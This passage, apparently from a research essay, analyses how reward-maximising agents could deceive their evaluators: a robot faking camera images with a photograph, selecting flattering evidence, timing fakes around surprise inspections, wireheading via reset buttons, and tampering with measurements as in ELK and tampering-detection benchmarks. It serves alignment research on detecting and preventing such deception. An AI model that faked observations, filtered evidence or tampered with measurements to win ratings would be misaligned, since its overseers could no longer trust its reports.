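Another commenter doubted that the conjecture was clear enough to assess, because people may not agree even informally on what it means to deceive an evaluator less capable than the agent. The commenter also compared the evaluator to the human in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system infers a person's goals from her behaviour. The system must first identify which part of the world is the human and which events are her actions. An agent that optimises for a badly defined concept will tend to exploit the errors in the definition.

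The author replied that people can use an evaluator without defining it mathematically. A person sits at a computer, sees the history and enters rewards. The agent's design doesn't refer to deception either. The concept appears only in arguments about what the agent will do, so a bad definition would ruin those arguments but could not affect the agent's behaviour.

This answers the worry about exploitation, but the conjecture still needs a definition before anyone can prove or refute it. Emmons and colleagues define a related concept, interference with observations. An action interferes with observations if another action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal. One signal is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state, just as anyone can blur a sharp picture but not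 reliably restore it.

On the reconstruction above, this definition doesn't cover deluding, because deluding changes the state from A to A′ and no other action has that effect. The same difficulty arises when a modeller includes a photograph in the state of the room. Emmons and colleagues also deliberately avoid the word "deception". They show that a human who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she considers 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Interference makes her less certain but not systematically wrong. The evaluator in the author's example would be wrong even if it knew the agent's policy, because it is mistaken about the world. It gives C a probability of 80% when the true state is BC.

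### Comparison with inverse reward design

One commenter thought the agent was a variation on inverse reward design. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that a designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and may not foresee others. They therefore treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants and interpret it in the context where the designer wrote it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward function if it leads to behaviour with high true utility in the training environment.

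For example, a designer might test the cleaning robot in a flat without plants and reward it for removing soil. In a flat with potted plants, a robot that took the reward literally would empty the pots. A robot using inverse reward design would estimate how likely the designer was to write this function under each possible goal. In a flat without plants, the function works equally well whether the designer wants soil left in pots or all soil removed. It therefore gives the robot no evidence about pots, and the robot remains as unsure as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan cautiously under this uncertainty, so it would probably leave the plants alone.

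The designer is in a similar position to an evaluator who is certain that the world is the training environment. The author says that if the agent in the post believed this about its evaluator, it would probably behave much like an agent using inverse reward design. The post's agent is more general because it also considers many other beliefs the evaluator might hold. It also supplies the rule of evidence that Dewey's value-learning agent leaves to the designer.

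The comparison suggests another way to think about a low q. If nobody taped anything over a lens during the tests, a function that rewards images of clean floors is no evidence of whether a photograph of a clean floor has any value. A cautious robot would avoid photographs for the same reason it avoids the pots, provided that its possible goals include one in which such a photograph is worthless.

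### Ratings with more than one explanation

An agent that learns both beliefs and values from the same rewards may be unable to separate them. Lang and Forré analyse a simpler problem in which the learner already knows the person's beliefs. They describe each course of events by how strongly each of a list of features is present, such as "the floor is clean" or "a photograph covers the lens". The person assigns a value to every feature. The true worth of a course of events to her is the sum of these values, weighted by the features' true strengths. Her feedback is the same sum, but weighted by the strengths she believes the features have after seeing an observation.

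Take the owner who, after seeing an ordinary image of a clean floor, gives a probability of 70/71 to a clean floor and 1/71 to a photograph. Let c be the value she places on a clean floor, and f the value she places on a dirty floor with a photograph over the lens. Her rating is (70c + f)/71. If she gives 70/71, the robot knows only that

70c + f = 70.

One solution is c = 1 and f = 0, which describes an owner who wants a clean floor. Another is c = 69/70 and f = 1, which describes an owner who slightly prefers the photograph. The robot would have to clean for the first owner and tape up the photograph for the second, although both owners give the same rating.

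A second observation can determine c and f if it changes what she believes. When the clock in the image has stopped, the weights of the two possibilities are 0.7 and 1, and her rating is (0.7c + f)/1.7. If she gives 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, then 0.7c + f = 0.7, and the only solution of both equations is c = 1 and f = 0. Lang and Forré call a model of someone's beliefs complete when her feedback leaves no such ambiguity about what she values. They prove that the model is complete if her beliefs about the various observations together span all the combinations of features that can occur. If an owner's beliefs never give any weight to photographs, her feedback leaves f completely undetermined.

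The method fails if the robot is wrong about her beliefs. Suppose she doesn't notice that the clock has stopped, and rates both images 70/71. A robot that assumes she did notice will infer that she thought the second image was probably a photograph and didn't mind. Under its model, the two ratings can be equal only if c and f are equal, so it concludes that she values a photograph as much as a clean floor. It then prefers the photograph, which is more reliable than cleaning, and so deceives her while trying to give her what she wants.

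Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model a person's beliefs exactly or even has an explicit list of the features she uses, so they look for a weaker requirement, which they call covering. A model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If it is also complete, it can replace the true model for inferring what she values. The robot's model in the clock example does not cover the true one, since it can't represent an owner who rates both images equally but values only the clean floor. To build models that do, Lang and Forré suggest adapting foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, in the hope that their internal features can be translated into human ones. They call this proposal preliminary and leave the experiments to later work.

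The agent in the post keeps more than one model of the evaluator. It could explain the equal ratings by supposing that the owner has a different prior and thinks clocks often stop. But it will also keep the hypothesis that she recognises photographs and likes them. An owner who never suspects a photograph and values only clean floors will give a 1 for every image of a clean floor, and so will an owner who recognises every photograph and likes photographs as much as clean floors. If the agent only shows them such images, no number of ratings will distinguish the two owners, and the agent's choice will depend on its prior.

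With the earlier figures for 30 evenings, cleaning is worth 24 to either owner. Taping up the photograph is worth 28.5 to the owner who likes photographs and nothing to the other. The robot will therefore tape it up if it is more than about 84% sure that its owner likes photographs. It would be maximising the true utility as well as it could, but if it was wrong, the owner would go on giving high ratings for a dirty floor.

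The robot can do better by letting her find out. Suppose it considers the two owners equally likely. On the first evening it tapes up the photograph where she can see it, and it goes back to cleaning if she objects. This is worth about 28.5 if she likes photographs and 29 × 0.8 = 23.2 if she doesn't, an average of about 26, compared with 24 for cleaning throughout. The paper's argument works here, because the robot gains by making sure she knows the true state. But it gains only because it is unsure which owner it has. A robot that was 99% confident she liked photographs would expect to gain very little by checking.

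The agent can also misread rewards that did not come from the evaluator's judgement. It assumes that every reward comes from the evaluator's beliefs and utility function, so it cannot account for a typing error or a faulty cable. If the robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower and returns a 1, the agent can conclude only that the owner likes having a robot in the shower, or that she believes the robot is somewhere better. It might then go back because it thinks she wants it there, though never for the sake of the reward.

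## Why faked observations seem unlikely, and when that judgement fails

In the example with seven states, a reward-maximiser gains by deluding whenever the evaluator's q is below 5/17, or about 29%. Few people would put q anywhere near that high for their own cameras. They could defend a much lower figure by citing experience, the simplicity of the ordinary explanation, or a philosophical argument against theories that would make all evidence worthless. These are good reasons to think that a camera is unlikely to show a false image by accident, but they are much weaker when an agent gains from a good image.

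### Experience

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has compared 998 camera images with the room and found every one genuine. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn such a record into a probability, gives an event that has not happened in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. Her q for the next image is therefore 1/1,000, or 0.1%.

This figure is only as reliable as her checks. If she had looked at the 998 images without visiting the room, she would have mistaken a convincing photograph of a clean floor for a real one, and she would have recorded only the fakes she could notice.

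The rule also assumes that the next image comes from the same process as the earlier ones. If her old camera was bolted to the wall and nothing in the flat gained from a good image, she can use her record to estimate how often a coat falls over a lens. She can learn very little from it about a robot that has an arm, a roll of tape and a reason to use them. Even a record of earlier robots may lead her to underestimate the risk if the new one is better at finding ways to fake an image.

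### Simplicity

In AIXI's prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose one program describes the flat with a working camera, and a second program, 20 bits longer, describes the same flat with a delusion box. The second program starts with 2^−20 of the first program's weight, or about one millionth.

If the box returns exactly the images that the first program predicts, the odds are still a million to one after ten thousand images, just as one clean image didn't change the odds between the clean room and the photograph. Good-looking images can't change q if it rests on simplicity alone.

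The 20-bit figure depends on the box being an addition to the world. But a description of the flat may already include a robot that maximises its rating, an arm that reaches the lens and a photograph in a drawer. The fake then follows from these details, just as a clean floor follows from a robot and a mop. Explaining why such a robot doesn't use the photograph might even take extra bits.

There may also be many possible boxes. A thousand programs, each with a different box that adds 20 bits to its length, have a combined weight of about 0.1% of the boxless program's.

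Finally, the length of a program depends on the programming language. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a theory that uses a similar prior to predict what an observer will experience next. The theory counts a statistical claim as a prediction only if it holds whichever universal computer is used to measure length. A claim that depends on a 20-bit difference between two programs doesn't count, because changing the computer can easily shift their relative lengths by more than that.

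### Theories that undermine their own evidence

The philosophical argument comes from a debate in cosmology. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer that forms by chance out of randomly moving particles. Such observers would form extremely rarely, but in a universe that lasted long enough they would vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and many would have exactly the memories and surroundings of some ordinary person. Carroll (2017) says in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that the leading cosmological model arguably describes such a universe.

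Repeating an observation does not help show that it is genuine. In a dialogue Carroll invents, a scientist checks his telescope a second time and finds the radiation left over from the Big Bang still there. He argues that a chance arrangement should have dissolved by then. His colleague replies that in a randomly fluctuating universe, nearly everyone who remembers checking twice is also a chance arrangement.

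Carroll accepts that no evidence could noticeably lower the probability of such a theory. But anyone who believed it would have to conclude that her knowledge of physics, including the physics that led her to the theory, had probably also come together by chance. He calls such theories cognitively unstable, meaning that they cannot be both true and justifiably believed, and recommends giving them a prior of zero or very close to it.

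Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, attributes the same proposal to David Chalmers and raises a worry about it. The proposal would naturally extend to other deceived observers, such as simulated creatures with false beliefs, and people might be able to control whether those exist. Suppose engineers plan to build a system that will create huge numbers of them if and only if a nuclear war starts. Anyone who has ruled out the existence of so many deceived creatures must then expect that something will mysteriously stop the engineers or that there will never be a nuclear war. A choice of prior is not a good reason to believe either. Elga calls the objection far from decisive, but it applies with some force to the robot's owner. If she ruled out photographs over her lens on principle, she could rig a machine to tape one up whenever the boiler failed, and conclude that the boiler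 would never fail.

Evidence also can't raise a prior of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. The probability would stay at zero even if the owner watched the robot print the photograph. In *1% Skepticism*, Eric Schwitzgebel instead gives a probability of about 1% to all radically sceptical scenarios combined. Evidence that is 100 times as probable under deception as without it would raise a 1% prior to about 50%, but would raise a prior of one in a billion only to about one in ten million.

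Others doubt that the special rule is needed. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough, because most chance observers would have disordered experiences. Suppose there are a billion possible disordered experiences for every ordered one. Under a theory with only ordinary observers, the probability is spread over just the ordered experiences, while under a theory in which random brains are overwhelmingly common, it is spread over all of them. Any particular ordered experience is therefore about a billion times as probable under the first theory, and the second would need a prior about a billion times higher to end up equally probable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a relatively brief explanation of boltzmann brains* reaches a similar conclusion from simplicity, since it takes many more bits to specify one random brain in a vast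 universe than a human on an orderly Earth.

Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, says that zero priors face serious difficulties and prefers to limit the domain in which the cosmological model applies. McQueen and Müller disagree about a further solution and leave readers to decide.

But even if Carroll is right, his argument does not justify a near-zero q for the photograph. A photograph over the lens deceives the owner about one room. She can believe the photograph is there without doubting her memory, her eyes or the physics of cameras, so the belief does not undermine itself. Chalmers does not rule out every hypothesis of this general kind either, and maintains in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that we can't know we're not in a simulation.

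### When many tricks are possible

In a later paper, *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025), Elga argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines someone who swallows a pill and then reads on the bottle that the drug, Labelscramble, makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. She can compare how probable this experience was under each hypothesis. If she had already ruled out every other way of seeing those words, she should be certain that she took the drug. She can reach this conclusion without trusting her reading, so it isn't undermined by the fact that people on the drug can't read labels.

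Usually there are other explanations, such as a mislabelled bottle or a different drug. Suppose there are 100 "fishy" hypotheses, as Elga calls them, with a prior of 0.01% each, and her experience is 1,000 times as probable under any of them as under the ordinary hypothesis. Their combined probability rises from 1% to about 91%, but each one rises to only about 0.9%. She should be confident that something is wrong without being confident of any particular explanation.

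The robot's owner can make the corresponding mistake when she sets q. She might consider a photograph, a looped recording, a mirror and a tampered cable one by one, and dismiss each as too unlikely to worry about. But the rating should depend on the probability that the robot has used at least one of them.

### Why the deceiver's purpose matters

In philosophy's standard case of deception, scientists use a computer to feed false experiences to a brain in a vat. *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (Huemer, 2016) answers the sceptic by separating a broad version of the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis from a narrow one.

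The broad version specifies only how the experiences arise, so it predicts hardly anything about their content. To illustrate, Huemer had a computer generate 200 images by giving each of a million pixels a random colour, and they all looked like the same static. Even if the scientists would choose something more coherent, as the sceptic could reply, they might want to produce pleasure, art or the sensation of purple. Only a few of their possible purposes would lead them to simulate a dull life in the early twenty-first century. Their equipment would also have to run without noticeable delays, failures or unfinished areas.

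The narrow version adds that the scientists are simulating exactly such a life, with perfect equipment. This addition makes the hypothesis predict the evidence well but lowers its prior. Huemer explains, in a reply to readers of his book *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, that one can always add an assumption A to a hypothesis B so that together they imply the evidence. The prior of the combined hypothesis is P(B) × P(A | B), and P(A | B) cannot be larger than the probability of the evidence given B alone. The sceptic therefore gains nothing by adding the assumption.

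The same reasoning protects the owner from accidents. Suppose something covers the lens on one evening in 100, and an object that got there by chance has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking like a clean floor. The chance of a false clean image on any given evening is then 1 in 10 million. But if the robot covered the lens to get a good rating, the object is certain to look like a clean floor, and the chance rises to 1 in 100.

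Huemer's answer depends on not knowing what the scientists want, and Page's depends on random brains having random experiences. But the owner knows what the robot gains from, so she can predict that its faked observations will look like success.

### When the agent chooses whether to fake

Suppose a robot has a difficult cleaning job. When it works honestly, it succeeds and the result looks good 30% of the time. In a fraction f of cases, it has a delusion box, which it always uses and which always makes the result look good.

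Fakes then make up a fraction f of all cases, and genuine successes make up 0.3(1 − f). The chance that a good-looking result is fake is

f/(f + 0.3(1 − f)).

| f | Good-looking results per 100 cases | Fakes among them | Chance that a good-looking result is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.1 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 30.7 | 1 | 3% |
| 10% | 37 | 10 | 27% |
| 50% | 65 | 50 | 77% |

An evaluator who takes a base rate of 0.1% from experience will always use the first row, so she will estimate 0.3% even when the right answer is 3% or 77%. That base rate may have been accurate in the past, but the frequency of fakes now depends on how often the agent has a delusion box and whether it chooses to use it.

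A good-looking result is also more likely to be fake when the job is hard. If honest work succeeded only 1% of the time, a good-looking result would have an even chance of being fake at f = 1%. An evaluator should therefore be most careful with impressive results on tasks she has good reason to think the agent can't do.

In this example, the evaluator's q should equal f, because the agent uses every box it has. More generally, q should be the chance that a box is available times the chance that the agent uses it. An agent like Hibbard's, whose objective is about the floor, might have a box in half of all cases and never use it to fake a clean floor. The owner could then safely trust its images, but only if she had some other reason to believe this was its objective.

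### The cost of too much suspicion

The owner could try to be safe by assuming f = 50%. If f is really 1%, she will give a genuine success a probability of only 23%, when she should give it 97%.

Suppose she acts on a result only if she thinks it is more likely genuine than fake. If she assumes f = 50% when it is really much lower, she ignores every good-looking result, and in 100 cases she rejects about 30 genuine successes to avoid one fake. If she instead assumes f = 0.1% when it is really 50%, she accepts 65 results, of which 50 are fake.

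Suspicion may also discourage honest work. Suppose her rating equals the probability she gives to a genuine success, and the effort of trying to clean reduces the robot's payoff by 0.1. If she believes f is 1%, a robot without a box expects 0.3 × 0.97, or about 0.29, from trying, so it cleans. If she believes f is 50%, it expects 0.3 × 0.23, or about 0.07, and it does better by doing nothing. A robot with a box still gets a rating of 0.23 for its fakes, down from 0.97, so it may keep faking after the honest robot has given up.

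### Evidence that can tell the cases apart

More images from the same camera don't help the owner much, for the same reason that a second look through the telescope didn't. If the photograph is still on the lens, the new images will also show a clean floor.

She may learn something about f without looking at any images. If she finds a receipt for a life-size photograph of her floor, or watches the robot build the box, she can stop relying on the 0.1% from her old camera. If she knows from supervised trials that honest work succeeds 30% of the time, a success rate of 65% is also a strong sign that something is wrong. A careful robot could avoid giving this sign by using its box only occasionally, but it would then gain less from the box.

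A second, independent channel makes faking harder. Suppose that only one in ten of the robots that can fake the camera's image can also fake the reading of a dust sensor, and that the others know this and work honestly. If f = 50% for the camera alone, a robot can fake both in 5% of cases. The chance that a result which looks good on both is fake drops from 77% to about 15%. But if both signals travel through one cable that the robot can reach, the second channel gives no extra protection.

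Some fakes have flaws that an observer can detect. Huemer suggests that a brain in a vat might notice delays, bugs and places that the computer hasn't yet filled in. The owner could likewise ask the robot to turn its camera towards a corner that the photograph doesn't cover. If nothing looks wrong, how much she learns depends on how good the robot is at faking. If 90% of its fakes show a flaw, a flawless image reduces the odds of a fake by a factor of ten, but if only 1% do, it hardly changes the odds. Even if she sees a flaw, she may not be able to tell what caused it. Elga discusses a philosopher's example in which a man out walking hears a glitch in the sounds of the street, followed by alien voices discussing the brain in their vat. The man should suspect that something is going on, but a practical joke or a brief seizure would be a better guess than the vat.

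The owner can also visit the room without warning. If f is 1%, about one in 31 good-looking results will turn out to be fake, and if f is 50%, about three in four will. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no fakes in five visits is about 85% at f = 1% and 0.07% at f = 50%. She can therefore choose between the two values of f after a handful of visits.

Visits can also change what the robot does. Suppose a good-looking result earns 1, and the owner visits on a fraction c of evenings and gives any fake she finds a rating of 0. Faking is worth 1 − c and honest work is worth 0.3, so she has to visit on more than 70% of evenings to make honest work the better choice. If she rates a fake −6 instead, faking is worth 1 − 7c, so slightly more than 10% of evenings is enough. This works only if the robot expects visits but can't predict when they will happen. A robot that could predict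 them would take down its photograph beforehand, and the owner would find no fakes however high f was.

### Evidence that someone has selected

An agent can mislead an evaluator with genuine observations. Suppose a floor has ten patches, each with an even chance of being clean. A camera pointed at a random patch will show a clean one half the time. A robot that photographs all ten and sends only the best picture will show a clean one 99.9% of the time. The robot has chosen which picture the owner sees, but by the usual test it has manufactured nothing, because the patch determines what the picture shows.

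The Alignment Forum's entry on *filtered evidence* defines it as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains the problem with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports truthfully that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer to how probable it now is that the coin favours heads is "almost anything", because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report. Three possible rules give very different results:

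| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before seeing the results | 89% |
| Reports every flip that was heads | 6% |
| Reports three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |

Under the second rule, the other seven flips must have been tails. Under the third, the report shows only that at least three flips were heads, which is likely with either coin.

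The listener should therefore condition on the fact that a speaker with a certain rule made this report, not just on the report's content. Elga likewise recommends that when someone turns out to be a liar, we stop accepting what he says and treat his saying it as the evidence. The owner should ask how likely this robot would be to send her this picture if the floor were clean, and how likely if it were dirty. To answer, she needs to know the robot's rule for choosing pictures, and she may have no good way to find it out.

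It would again be too suspicious of her to refuse to learn anything from a robot that selects its evidence. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Selected facts are still true, and someone who already knows the best evidence on both sides has no reason to assume that more is hidden.

Weak evidence from a motivated source can count against the conclusion the source is promoting. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a page on Gwern.net, models arguments as data points and shows that this inference can be valid when someone has censored the data. If the robot could have sent any of ten pictures and the one it sent shows a slightly dusty patch, the other nine are probably worse. However, the robot may know that she reasons this way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that an advocate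 who expects listeners to count a weak argument against its conclusion can deliberately argue badly for the side he wants them to reject.

Yudkowsky prefers to look in the box himself. When that is impossible, he thinks that hearing two advocates with opposite interests is almost as good as hearing one honest inquirer, at least when there are only two possible answers. The owner could let a second robot choose pictures of the same floor and reward it for every patch of dirt it finds. If the floor is clean, the second robot will have nothing to send, unless it also has a delusion box and uses it to fake a picture of dirt.

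## Tests with trained systems

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) uses a scaled-down version of AIXI that runs in a web browser to test how an agent behaves when its simulated world contains a delusion box. The agent moves around a maze of square tiles, one of which dispenses reward, and plans six steps ahead. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward is the largest whole number JavaScript can safely store, about 10^16. The agent starts by searching for the dispenser, but once the sensor-altering tile is within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight to that tile. After that, every action earns the same reward, so the agent does nothing useful again.

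The agent heads for the tile without having visited it, so its model must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore does not test whether an agent would discover a box. The size of the reward also makes the choice easy. If honest work in the maze gave a reward of 100 a step, a one in a trillion chance of getting 10^16 would still give an expected reward of 10,000 a step. Ring and Orseau's box gives no more than the best honest reward, so their agent may need to be fairly confident that the box exists. Aslanides offers the demonstration as an illustration of wireheading.

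The same software illustrates two of the other theoretical results. In one run, the agent started out strongly believing that the tiles next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points a step forever. It lost only 1 point a step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there until the end and never learned that there were no traps, like the robot that never touched its lens. In another run, two knowledge-seeking agents stayed beside a source of random noise while a KL-KSA agent explored the maze. Trained agents can have a similar weakness. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which curiosity-driven agents could change the channel on a television. The television drastically slowed their learning, although some still found the real reward.

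### A button that resets the reward

Aslanides's agent calculates the expected reward of its plans. A trained agent usually starts by acting almost at random, and a training algorithm makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what such agents do when they can take their reward directly. In the main task, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task gives reward only at the end, so an agent acting at random seldom gets any to learn from. Designers often add internal rewards to help with this.

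Metoyer's internal reward works like the relief of hunger. The agent has four needs, which are to see a new view, pick something up, drop something, and open or close a door or a box. Each need h starts every episode (one attempt at the task) at 0.5 and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The needs combine into a total drive

V = Σ w × h²,

where w is the weight of each need, and the agent's internal reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Metoyer had a computer search for good weights and other settings, training agents with 240 candidate rewards on two tasks. The version used in the test has weights of 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so V starts at 0.25 × 2.558, or about 0.64. Picking up the key for the first time pays 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. Only the need for new views grows back.

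Metoyer then trained new agents from scratch with this reward, doing 20 runs, each with a different random seed, in each of two conditions. In one condition, a seventh action did nothing. In the other, it set every need to zero, which gave the agent the whole remaining drive as reward at once. The search had never included a working reset. Before the test, Metoyer publicly registered a prediction that learning would collapse.

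| | Reset does nothing | Reset empties the needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Steps spent on the reset, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |
| Mean internal reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, and a run counts as solved if the rate averages at least 90% near the end. Agents with no internal reward scored 0.286 in a separate set of runs. An internal reward that the agent could reset therefore appears to be worse than having none, although Metoyer did not register a test of that comparison.

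These agents did not press the reset constantly, as Olds's rats pressed their lever. They pressed it on 7.9% of their steps by the end, although early on they had exceeded the 14.3% expected of an agent choosing at random among seven actions. Metoyer had planned to call the behaviour "wireheading-like" if the score was low and the agents pressed the reset more than once an episode, but concedes that the second condition was too weak, since an agent acting at random would easily meet it in a long, failed episode. Metoyer therefore treats the fall in the score as the main evidence. Still, these agents pressed the reset more often than agents whose reset did nothing, which learned almost never to press it.

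They were also poor at maximising reward. An episode's total internal reward equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so it cannot exceed 0.64 however many times the agent presses the reset. Agents with the working reset collected only 0.045 more internal reward per episode than the others, and they gave up most of the task reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, an earlier paper by Metoyer, the typical shortest solution to this task took 17 steps. A good reward-maximiser would have pressed the reset once and then taken such a route, collecting about 1.6 in total before any discount for delay.

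Learning may have collapsed because a press removes the agent's guidance. After a press, picking up the key or opening the door earns no reward for the rest of the episode, because those needs do not grow back. This would explain why the agents learned no faster than ones without an internal reward, but they did worse. It is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in *Satisfied, Not Solving* all the needs grew back and learning still collapsed. There, agents solved the same task in 2 of 80 runs with a working reset and 71 of 80 without one. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

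Penalizing each press helped if the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run in the earlier study solved the task, but with 0.01 only 3 of 20 did. In a simplified version of the task, the best possible agent would stop pressing once the penalty reached about 0.011. The trained agents needed the larger penalty even though the best plan solved the task whatever the penalty.

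A designer can penalize an action only if she knows it is a way to tamper. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search for a reward, because selection can remove only the failures that occur during that search. The later test covered one searched reward, one task and one training algorithm, so it does not show how often such collapses would happen elsewhere.

### The guarded diamond

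The software recorded whether the agents reached the goal, so Metoyer could see that they were failing. An evaluator with only a camera has no such record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a vault with a diamond inside and a lot of machinery to protect it. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for her to operate, so she has an AI system do it.

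The system's predictor takes recent camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera keeps showing it on its pedestal.

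The owner could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are sensible. However, they want a method that works even in the worst case, and they don't want her to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

Their alternative starts from the predictor's accuracy. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so the information the owner needs is somewhere inside the model. They call this latent knowledge, and the problem is to get the model to report it. The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers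 correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues show how this could fail by describing two reporters that might result. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. As with the recorded rooms that a person labelled clean or dirty, correct answers fit both reporters, while mistaken ones favour the human simulator.

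A human simulator also inherits the evaluator's low q. Asked about a dirty floor behind a photograph, it would be 98.6% sure that the floor was clean, just as the cleaning robot's owner would be, even if the predictor's calculation included the photograph and so had the information to correct her mistake.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions early the following year. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000. Some proposals contained ideas or counterexamples new to the organisers, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

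### What training on answers cannot guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about the worry over the human simulator. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. The evaluator rewards whichever answer matches her own best guess. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the probabilities in its environment change.

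The first result on training is that if an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will copy her judgement instead of answering honestly. For instance, if she always overlooks dirt under the rug, then whenever there is dirt there, the agent gets more reward for answering "clean" than for answering honestly.

In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method also doesn't favour any one agent over others that do equally well in training, it may produce an agent that copies her judgement. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle faults in harder ones. An agent trained on her labels could learn to predict either whether a program works or whether she would think it works, and either prediction would get a perfect score in training.

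The second theorem shows only that this may happen. It gives no probability, and it depends on the training method having no bias towards particular agents. An actual method might favour the honest agent, perhaps because translating is simpler than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues examined several ways to encourage such a bias and argued that none was sufficient.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world. These assumptions all make honesty easier to obtain, so dropping them would hardly help the developers. They also assume robust capability, which is more questionable because real systems do not respond optimally to every change in their environment. The result applies only to training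 that depends on the agent's behaviour, and developers may also be able to examine a model's internals.

### Looking for tampering inside a model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for testing whether a detector can distinguish faked successes from genuine ones. Each example includes several measurements of whether an outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In some of the untrusted examples, all the measurements indicate that the outcome occurred when it did not. The detector is given no correct labels for the untrusted examples.

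The first set recreates the guarded diamond in short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list called a vault, and lines of code representing a robber and a protector then change the list's contents. Three checks measure the hardness of the hardest item in the vault, the shine of the shiniest, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. A program might remove the diamond but leave an equally hard rock in the vault, and alter the other two checks.

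| Task | What the detector has to judge | Share of good-looking untrusted training cases that were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Whether the vault still contains a diamond | 20% |
| Stories | Whether a fictional AI really made its target profit, or only made its auditor think so | 45% |
| Text properties | Whether a text met a certain condition, judging by changes that other conditions could also cause | 9% |
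| Functions | Whether a program is correct, or only passes its tests | 11% |

Roger and colleagues first trained language models to predict the measurements. They then attached probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it calculates between its input and its output) as input. One of the best probes relied on disagreements between measurements. If the vault seems to contain something as hard as a diamond but its description mentions no diamond, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The researchers trained the probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every measurement looked good.

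They scored each technique by the probability that it would rate a random genuine success above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For comparison, they trained another detector on the true labels, which a real evaluator would not have. On the diamond task, four techniques beat the simple baselines, but the paper reports their scores inconsistently. Its main text puts them well below the detector trained on true labels, while its summary table puts them close to it. Probes also beat the baselines on the stories and the text properties, but scored far below that detector. On the functions, the baselines beat the new techniques, and neither scored close to the detector trained on true labels.

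The models were small, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and none of them had learned to tamper, so the researchers constructed the examples. The text and function tasks also lack failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence behind, which the researchers expect in reality. The benchmark therefore shows that a model's activations can contain usable signs of tampering, but does not give a detection rate for an agent that tampers on its own.

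Later work supports the idea that a model can carry information that its answers do not reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced test about what followed from given premises, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe of the model's activations scored at least 0.90 on each of 30 kinds of problem kept out of its training. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an auditing model had to discover a secret that experimenters had trained another model to keep. It succeeded more often when it also received information from inside that model. The same kind of information taken from the model before it learned the secret did not help.

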